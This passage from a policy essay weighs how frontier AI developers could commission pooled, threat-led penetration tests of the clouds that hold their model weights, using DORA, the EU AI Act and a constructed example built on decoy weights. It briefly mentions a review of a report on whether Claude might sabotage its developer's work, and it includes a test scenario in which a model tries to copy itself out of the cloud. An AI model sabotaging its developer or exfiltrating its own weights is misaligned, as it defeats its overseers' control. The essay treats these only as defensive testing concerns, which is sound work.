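Anthropic's earlier plans came closer to a TLPT than anything it has since reported. In October 2024, it described non-binding plans to hire outside red teams to simulate sophisticated attacks, including theft by insiders and tampering with its software suppliers. It also planned to place fake model weights that would raise an alarm if an intruder touched them. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic added that it expected regular, broad tests by well-known outside experts.

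A test under these plans could have included a partner's cloud if the partner agreed. Anthropic has not published a scope or result showing that any test did. It may have good reasons for not publishing these, since even a summary could reveal which systems the testers found weak.

Most of the outside work Anthropic has disclosed concerns other risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the evidence and reasoning in that report. METR also reviewed part of the February 2026 risk report, the first under version 3.0. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) finds that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

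The second review suggests that outside reviewers will contradict Anthropic in public. A similar review of Anthropic's security could be useful, especially if the reviewer saw private evidence from the cloud providers. But METR assessed written arguments about how models behave, so its reviews don't show how well the weights are protected.

Anthropic also says it holds a certificate for its AI management system under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and accepts reports of security flaws from outsiders. Like the banks' joint audits, the certificate does not replace a test attack.

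Anthropic's own red-teaming does not fill the gap either. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that it completed a goal for "world-class internal red-teaming" on 6 October 2026. That goal was about stopping people from tricking a model into giving dangerous answers, which a red team could do very well without ever trying to steal the weights.

Anthropic redacts details of its current protections from its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, so the lack of a published test is only weak evidence that none has taken place. But a bank, a government or a rival developer cannot rely on an unpublished test. They would need at least an independent statement of which systems the testers attacked and whether those included the cloud provider's.

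### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds legal duties to these voluntary promises. Article 55 requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable general models on the EU market, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer's duty therefore extends beyond its own offices and software to the data centres where its models run.

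But the duty falls on the developer, and the data centres may belong to Amazon. The AI Act does not give the developer a right to send testers into them, so it has to get that right by contract, as a bank does under DORA. The developer may have more to offer than a bank, because the cloud company wants to sell the developer's models, but it may also depend on that company for the machines it trains on.

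Developers can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply. *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes a statement from the experts who led drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter. They describe the Code as voluntary, and the chapter as one way to meet the duties for the most advanced models, such as OpenAI's o3.

Under that chapter, developers set a security goal that names the kinds of attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders. The argument between Habryka and Karnofsky could therefore arise again, this time with legal consequences. A developer that counts only its own staff as insiders might leave out an Amazon engineer who administers the copy of its model held there. The better reading of Article 55 would include that engineer, because the developer has to protect the infrastructure as well as the model.

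Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can require a developer to supply documents and information, which could include a list of every cloud that holds its weights, who can access each copy, and the results of any tests. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer could easily answer the first question, but for a copy on Bedrock it might struggle with the others, because AWS runs the account and keeps the logs. The developer would need a contract that obliges AWS to supply the evidence. Without one, the Commission might receive little more than the compliance documents AWS gives its other customers.

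In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that American law should also require developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include the unauthorised removal of a model's weights, whether or not anyone has used them to cause harm. Developers can only report incidents they know about, so for copies in partner clouds, lawmakers would probably have to require the provider to tell the developer.

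### When a developer falls under DORA

Whether an AI developer falls under DORA depends on the service it supplies to a bank and what the bank uses it for. Having a powerful model, or one that a bank's employee uses, is not enough by itself.

If a bank buys access to a model directly from the developer and uses it to draft advertisements, the developer is an ordinary ICT provider, and their contract needs DORA's basic terms. If the bank uses the model to decide which payments to block as fraudulent, the model probably supports a critical or important function, in which case the stricter terms apply, including the duty to take part in the bank's TLPT. Mondaq adds that banks should ask such developers about their dependence on subcontractors and clouds, and about passing obligations on to those suppliers.

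The developer could let testers attack the parts of its tenant that serve the bank. Like Murex, it could not authorise an attack on the underlying cloud, so it would need a similar promise of cooperation from its cloud provider to give the bank a fuller test.

If the bank buys the same model through Bedrock, its contract is with AWS. AWS runs the model in an account that the developer cannot enter, so AWS would have to admit the testers. The developer might count as a subcontractor if it still supplied a service, such as support or monitoring. If it had only delivered software, it could argue that it did not provide an ICT service to the bank. DORA's rules do not clearly settle this, and the answer would depend on the contracts.

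Even when DORA applies, a bank's TLPT is a poor way to protect the weights. Copying the weights would not stop payments or expose customers' files, so the bank would have little reason to make the weights a flag. It would care more about an attacker who altered the model to let certain fraudulent payments through. Testers attempting this might use some of the same routes as a weight thief, but they could stop once they had changed the model's answers.

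The European Supervisory Authorities have focused on a different danger, that attackers will use AI models against banks. *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026) warns that such models could find and exploit flaws quickly, target shared infrastructure, and turn one point of failure into a problem for many firms. It encourages banks to test themselves against AI-assisted attacks and to enforce security standards across their supply chain.

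They also suggest that annual penetration tests may no longer be frequent enough. The same reasoning would apply to a TLPT every three years. These suggestions are examples in an annex and add no new requirements. More frequent scans would catch some flaws sooner, but a full covert test takes too long to repeat every few weeks.

According to the statement of 31 July, the agencies, as Lead Overseers, have asked the relevant critical providers, including cloud providers, how they identify and manage the risks from frontier AI, and have used the answers to plan their oversight for 2027. They have started to add AI-related risks to their examination methods and expect next year's examinations to assess how well prepared providers are.

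Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the first list of critical providers, so the examiners will look at the cloud companies that host the weights, and they will do so to protect the banks that use the same clouds. If they found that too many engineers could reach a key-management system, they could recommend tighter access, which would also make a developer whose weights relied on that system safer. The examiners would have no duty to tell the developer about the finding.

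## A pooled test of a cloud that holds frontier models

Neither banks' TLPTs nor EU oversight of cloud providers is meant to protect model weights, so developers who want evidence about the security of a cloud they share would have to arrange a test themselves. Several groups have proposed outside security tests for AI developers, but their proposals differ in how much of a partner's cloud a test would cover.

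### Proposals for outside tests

The later proposals borrow from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identifies 38 ways to attack weights and defines five security levels, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND lists third-party red-team exercises among the steps that developers can take immediately. A developer could do this by hiring testers to attack its offices and its own cloud tenant, but they could test the provider's systems only if the provider agreed.

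*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible work on AI security. A detailed standard for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The standard would set out the testers' expertise, starting access and permitted attacks, and the length of the exercise. Possible targets include the systems that run models for customers, which often belong to a cloud company.

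Some of these co-authors work for Irregular, which sells red-team exercises. They disclose that their recommendations could expand Irregular's market, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs that this conflict of interest had influenced the work. The conflict is a reason to be careful with the ranking, because Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop it is based on. It matters less for the description of what a thorough test requires.

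The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI developers, wants developers to be able to reach the highest of RAND's five levels by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires developers to run exfiltration tests, which check whether data can leave a protected network. Developers choose how often to run them, and the requirement does not specify an outside tester. Developers must also continuously assess their suppliers, which would include a company that hosts the weights.

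However, the draft standard forbids any connection between the protected network and the outside world. That rule could suit a developer training a model in a partner's data centre, but not a cloud company selling access to a model to the public through a service such as Amazon's Bedrock.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend that teams from US intelligence agencies test the security of AI infrastructure. They use "AI infrastructure" for whatever developers need to build and deploy frontier systems, so it should cover a rented cloud. Their proposal could reach furthest into a provider's systems, if the provider consented or a law made its consent unnecessary.

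### Three developers on one cloud

The following example is constructed. Its companies are imaginary, and its arrangements adapt DORA's rules, which themselves cover only pools of financial firms.

Alder trains its model in its own tenant on the provider's cloud. Birch trains elsewhere but sells its model through the provider's service, so the provider runs the account that holds a copy of that model. Cedar trains its model in its own tenant and also sells it through the service. A hospital uses the same cloud.

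Under DORA, a test starts when the authority notifies the bank, normally every three years. The developers have no TLPT authority to notify them, so they write the trigger into their hosting contracts. A test is due every two years, or sooner if the provider makes a major change to its identity or key-management system. They don't require one for each new model, because a full test can take more than a year and they release models faster than that. They can also pool a test simply because they share a provider, whereas DORA requires that the test be likely to harm outside customers.

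The written agreement lets testers attack the provider's identity and key-management systems, its deployment tools and the machines that run models. Real model weights and other customers' systems are off limits. The agreement overrides the provider's public testing rules and specifies who pays for damage.

It also sets deadlines for repairs. Gekker and colleagues suggest, as an example, two weeks for urgent weaknesses and four for high-priority ones. Unlike in a pooled test under DORA, the provider must write its own remediation plan, and the testers return to test the repairs.

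Cedar uses the cloud in both ways, so it should lead the test by the standard financial authorities use to choose a designated entity. It directs the testers' work on the provider's systems but does not see the scenarios aimed at Alder's or Birch's own staff and software. DORA contains no such restriction on the designated entity.

As under DORA, the provider signs the testers' contract. Cedar has the right to instruct the testers, who must send their findings on the provider's systems to the provider, Cedar and the authority at the same time. The European Commission's conditions for testers can easily be applied here too, including the duty to remove any malware afterwards and securely delete information about the passwords and keys they compromised. The developers also require some of the testers to understand how companies train and run large models.

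A national cybersecurity agency agrees to oversee the test. It probably knows more about attacks on networks than a government AI institute does, though the institute might know more about models. The agency assigns two test managers, approves the scope and the plan, and issues an attestation at the end. No law gives the attestation force, so customers and governments decide how much to rely on it.

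The agency can also improve the intelligence behind the test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and notes that developers lack the classified intelligence available to governments. A private intelligence firm therefore has no documented weight theft to base its scenarios on, so it adapts attacks on other targets, such as the theft of Microsoft's signing key. The agency reviews these scenarios and can tell the firm that one is unrealistic without explaining how it knows.

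**Separate risk assessments** are as useful here as in finance, because the test could harm each developer in a different way. Alder worries that a crash will interrupt training. If it trains on 10,000 chips and saves its progress every 30 minutes, one crash could waste up to 5,000 chip-hours. Birch worries about an outage in the service that earns its revenue. Cedar, the lead developer, assesses the risks of testing all three companies together. The provider also writes an assessment, because only it can check whether the hospital shares a machine with one of the targets.

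### Decoy weights

The flags are decoys, because testers who copied real weights would create another copy that someone could steal. Like the fake weights that Anthropic once planned, the decoys can raise an alarm, but in this test they are also the testers' targets.

Each developer makes a decoy by taking a large model that anyone can already download, hiding a secret marker in it and giving it the name of a supposed new release. The decoy runs normally, and its theft would do no harm. A decoy made of random numbers would be easy to produce, but it would answer every question with gibberish, which might make the provider's staff suspicious. If it were never run, the testers could not try to read it from a chip's memory.

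The decoys must have the same protections as the real weights: encryption, staff permissions, checks before a machine receives the key, and limits on outgoing data. Birch delivers its decoy through the provider's usual process, and the engineers who install it think it is a real product. If the control team set up a special account instead, the testers might find weaknesses or strengths that the real accounts don't have.

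For each decoy, there are three flags. The testers try to:

- read the hidden marker;
- copy the whole file to storage that the agency controls outside the cloud;
- change some of the weights without setting off an alarm.

The third flag covers sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne worry that attackers could make a model serve their interests, but think poisoned training data is a more likely method than direct tampering.

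The parties choose four scenarios. In the first, criminals trick one of Alder's administrators. In the second, a state-backed group controls the account of a provider engineer and looks for Birch's decoy. In the third, the testers start in an ordinary customer's tenant and try to cross into the machines that hold Cedar's decoy.

In the fourth scenario, a model tries to copy itself out of the cloud, which banks don't normally test for. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider threat. The testers take over the software around Cedar's decoy and act as the model might. DORA's detailed rules would allow this as the one scenario based on a possible future threat.

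### The attack and its findings

The attack lasts 16 weeks. The testers have the provider engineer's account from the first day, because the agency thinks a state could obtain one.

In week 6, the testers find that a single engineer can approve a change to the software that runs models in the provider's service. They add a few lines that save a second copy of the weights. The key server accepts the altered software because it carries a valid approval, and the testers read the marker in Birch's decoy.

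They then try to copy the decoy out. It is one terabyte, and the account can send out only one megabyte a second. The provider's defenders notice the traffic and stop it after three days, when the testers have copied about 260 gigabytes, roughly a quarter of the file.

The defenders take another nine days to warn Birch, which has no logs of its own for that account. A test that ended when the testers read the marker would have missed both the useful limit and the late warning.

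The faulty approval process also endangers the real models. The ECB wants control teams to share a weakness immediately if it puts a bank in imminent danger. In week 6, the provider's members of the control team therefore start requiring a second approval for real models, through an update that looks routine. They leave the decoy's process unchanged until the testers have finished.

The parties divide the findings like this:

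| Finding | Full attack route | Summary only |
|---|---|---|
| One provider engineer could approve altered model software | Provider, Birch, Cedar, agency | Alder |
| The provider took nine days to warn Birch | Provider, Birch, Cedar, agency | Alder |
| One of Alder's administrators revealed a password | Alder, agency | Nobody |

Alder receives only a summary of the first two because it doesn't sell through the provider's service. Cedar does, so it would have good reason to ask for the full route even if it were not the lead developer.

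The agency publishes a short statement giving the dates, the testers' names, the types of system they attacked and whether the provider has repaired the urgent weaknesses. The agency does not reveal whose decoy the testers reached. The statement is useful because governments and other customers have little independent evidence about how well partner clouds protect weights.

### What pooling saves

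Suppose four developers each use the same three clouds, and each wants a test of all three. With 12 weeks of active attack per test, the totals are:

Separate tests: 4 developers × 3 clouds = 12 tests, or 144 weeks

Pooled tests: 1 test × 3 clouds = 3 tests, or 36 weeks

Each provider faces one attack instead of four, but each developer still takes part in three tests. Pooling therefore saves the providers more time than it saves the developers.

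The calculation assumes that a pooled test takes no more work than a separate one. This is optimistic, because the testers must examine how each developer uses the cloud. If 8 of the 12 weeks were spent on systems that everyone shares and 4 on one developer's deployment, a pool of four would need 8 + (4 × 4) = 24 weeks of work. Three pools would need 72 weeks, half the original total rather than a quarter. The testers could finish sooner by running several scenarios at once, but they would need more people.

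The saving also shrinks if the developers use different clouds. If the first cloud hosted all four, the second two and the third one, they would need seven separate tests, or 84 weeks. Pooling would reduce this to three tests, but the developer on the third cloud would have nobody to share with.

There are far fewer frontier developers than banks, so providers are less likely to face an unmanageable number of requests from them. A better reason for developers to pool may be that a provider might accept one attack on its key-management system when it would refuse four. Pooling would also make better use of the few testers who understand both network attacks and AI systems.

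### A small pool of rivals

Findings are hard to keep anonymous among three companies. If the testers reported that "one developer" had a badly configured key server, and Alder knew its own was sound, Alder would have only two candidates, whereas a bank in a pool of 20 would have 19. A small pool should therefore not rely on anonymity. The testers can report weaknesses in a developer's own systems only to that developer and the agency, as they did with Alder's password.

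Even findings about the provider could reveal trade secrets. The route to Birch's decoy might show how Birch divides its model among chips, or how much traffic it handles. Before the report reaches Cedar, the test managers remove details that aren't needed to understand the provider's weakness. They also make all the decoys the same size, so nobody can infer the size of an unreleased model. Gekker and colleagues suggest security-cleared assessors and several levels of disclosure for such cases, and argue that a company should not be able to limit the scope of a test by citing trade secrets.

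The provider's own interests may be harder to manage. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, and Google develops models that compete with others it hosts. An investor and the developer it backs might both prefer a gentle test, because a bad result could hurt them. A provider with its own models might use a place on the control team to learn how its rivals run theirs.

The agency could reduce these risks by refusing to let a developer lead the test if the provider owns a large stake in that developer. The provider could send only infrastructure staff to the control team and bar them from working on its models for a year. If the provider keeps its own model weights on the same systems, it could also add its own decoy, which would give it the same reason as the developers to want a thorough test.

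### Who chooses the testers

Testers may want further work from the provider they are testing. This conflict of interest is already a weakness of DORA's pooled tests, and it could be a bigger problem among AI companies because a few security firms may work for most of the developers and providers. A firm that helped Cedar design its defences should not test them, and the provider should not be able to reward a mild report with a consulting contract.

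Gekker and colleagues recommend rotating assessors, separating audits from advice and giving governments the authority to make spot checks. The agency could apply these recommendations by choosing the firm from an approved list. The provider would still sign the contract, since only it can authorise an attack on its systems. It would pay the full fee into a separate account before the attack began, so that it could not withhold money if it disliked the findings.

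Rotating testers will be difficult if only two or three firms are good enough. In exceptional circumstances, DORA's rules let banks hire testers who don't meet every formal requirement, provided that the banks manage the added risk. An AI pool could make a similar exception and pair an experienced red team with specialists in AI infrastructure. That seems better than hiring the same firm for every test, because testers who return to a familiar system may repeat the attacks that worked before.

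### Nobody has to take part

The developers and the provider in the example have no duty like the one DORA places on selected banks. The EU's AI Act doesn't specifically require this kind of test, and any test that British regulators ordered would be to protect the financial system.

The most practical time to ask is when a hosting contract comes up for renewal. The provider wants to sell the developers' models, and three developers who ask for the same clause have more influence than one. Their customers could also support them. For example, a government that plans to use Birch's model for sensitive work could ask for evidence that a test had included the provider's systems. Similar commercial pressure helped make banks' joint audits routine.

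A fourth developer might stay out of the test and still benefit from every repair. This would be unfair to the three that paid, but the test would be just as useful. The provider could make every developer contribute by covering the cost through its hosting prices, but it would then have another reason to keep the test cheap.

### What testers may not do

A state that wanted the weights could blackmail an engineer, threaten the engineer's family or spend years placing an agent inside the provider. The ECB says contracts with testers should forbid blackmail, as well as harming, threatening or bribing employees. An AI pool would have to forbid these actions too.

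Testers also have far less time and money than the attackers that Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to withstand. Those attackers could mount an operation comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. Six testers working for 16 weeks put in less than two person-years of work. If the state's operation lasted only two years, it would still involve more than 1,000 times as much work.

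Gekker and colleagues say that no commercial service can fully simulate such a state. They propose giving testers some of what a state might have obtained: an insider's credentials, the access an unknown software flaw would provide, entry to a building, and detailed knowledge of the system. The example uses this method when the testers start with an engineer's account, which lets them learn, without bribing anyone, what a bribed engineer could do.

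The pool could apply the same idea to hardware. It could place a machine with altered firmware in the data centre and check whether the key server refuses to send it the key to a decoy. A tester with a technician's pass could try to remove a disk that holds only a decoy. These attacks should use machines reserved for the test, so that a mistake doesn't affect the hospital.

But simulated access doesn't show how hard real access would be to get. If the testers reach a decoy with the engineer's account, the provider still needs to know how many engineers have such accounts and how well it vets them. An auditor could assess both better than a red team. If six people can copy the decoy in 16 weeks, a state almost certainly can, but their failure would be only weak evidence that a state would fail.

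### A test that the provider commissions

A provider could avoid the difficulties of a pool by hiring outside testers itself and giving every developer the same report. It could start without waiting for three rival developers to agree on a scope, and it could give the report to banks as well.

The main problem is that the provider would choose the targets. In the example, it might have tested the separation between tenants thoroughly but left out its own deployment tools, where the testers found the most serious weakness. A report that described the tenant separation as strong could be accurate and still mislead Birch.

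Developers could make this option more useful by asking in their contracts for a say in the scope, a decoy of their own among the targets, and a summary directly from the testers. With all three, the exercise would be close to a pooled test, though it would lack a lead developer and a public authority. It may be the best available option for a cloud that hosts only one frontier developer.

### A test that a government runs

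Government testers could simulate a hostile state more closely than commercial ones, and Gekker and colleagues expect government red teams that draw on real intelligence to produce better assessments. They also suggest that continuous testing may be more valuable than occasional exercises, and cite the US nuclear regulator, which stations at least two inspectors full-time at every operating reactor site. A permanent team at a cloud provider could examine changes as they happened, whereas the pool in the example might not examine them for two years.

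The parties would have to trust the government with what it found. An intelligence agency that found a previously unknown flaw in a hyperscaler's virtualisation layer might want to keep it secret and use it in operations against other countries. A law or agreement could require the agency to report every flaw to the provider at once, but outsiders would struggle to check that it did. European banks and governments that use the same cloud might also object to American intelligence officers attacking it, and the provider could lose customers by agreeing to the test.

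Dividing the work would reduce the problem. The government could supply scenarios and review the testers' plan, as the agency does in the example, while a private firm carried out the attack. A government team could test the separate facilities that a developer uses only for its most sensitive models, where no foreign customer shares the machines.

### Technical proof of isolation

Confidential computing can provide some evidence about a cloud without an attack. It lets a developer's key server check a machine's software every time the machine requests the weights, far more often than a test every two years. According to Gekker and colleagues, Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring the technique to the systems that run the developers' models.

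They also suggest mathematically proving particular security properties, such as that a part of the network can never send out more than a set amount of data. In the example, such a proof would have given Birch firmer evidence about the limit of one megabyte a second than the testers could, because the testers showed only that they had not exceeded it themselves.

But proofs and software checks cover only what someone thought to specify. In the example, the key server's check worked as designed, and the fault was in who could approve the software.

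Current hardware also leaves gaps. Gekker and colleagues warn that even the most advanced deployments depend on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights if an attacker compromised it. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on protections in the main processor to isolate their memory, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. A sealed device built only to hold weights and run a model could remove many of these components, but Gekker and colleagues think it is probably several years from production. Even with such a device, someone could train an imitation of the model on its answers.

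For now, developers could use technical checks to decide where testers should spend their time. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to examine a sample of AI chips before accepting them, to confirm that the host computer cannot read the chips' memory and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. If the chips pass, the pool's testers can spend fewer weeks on memory and more on the people and tools that approve software.
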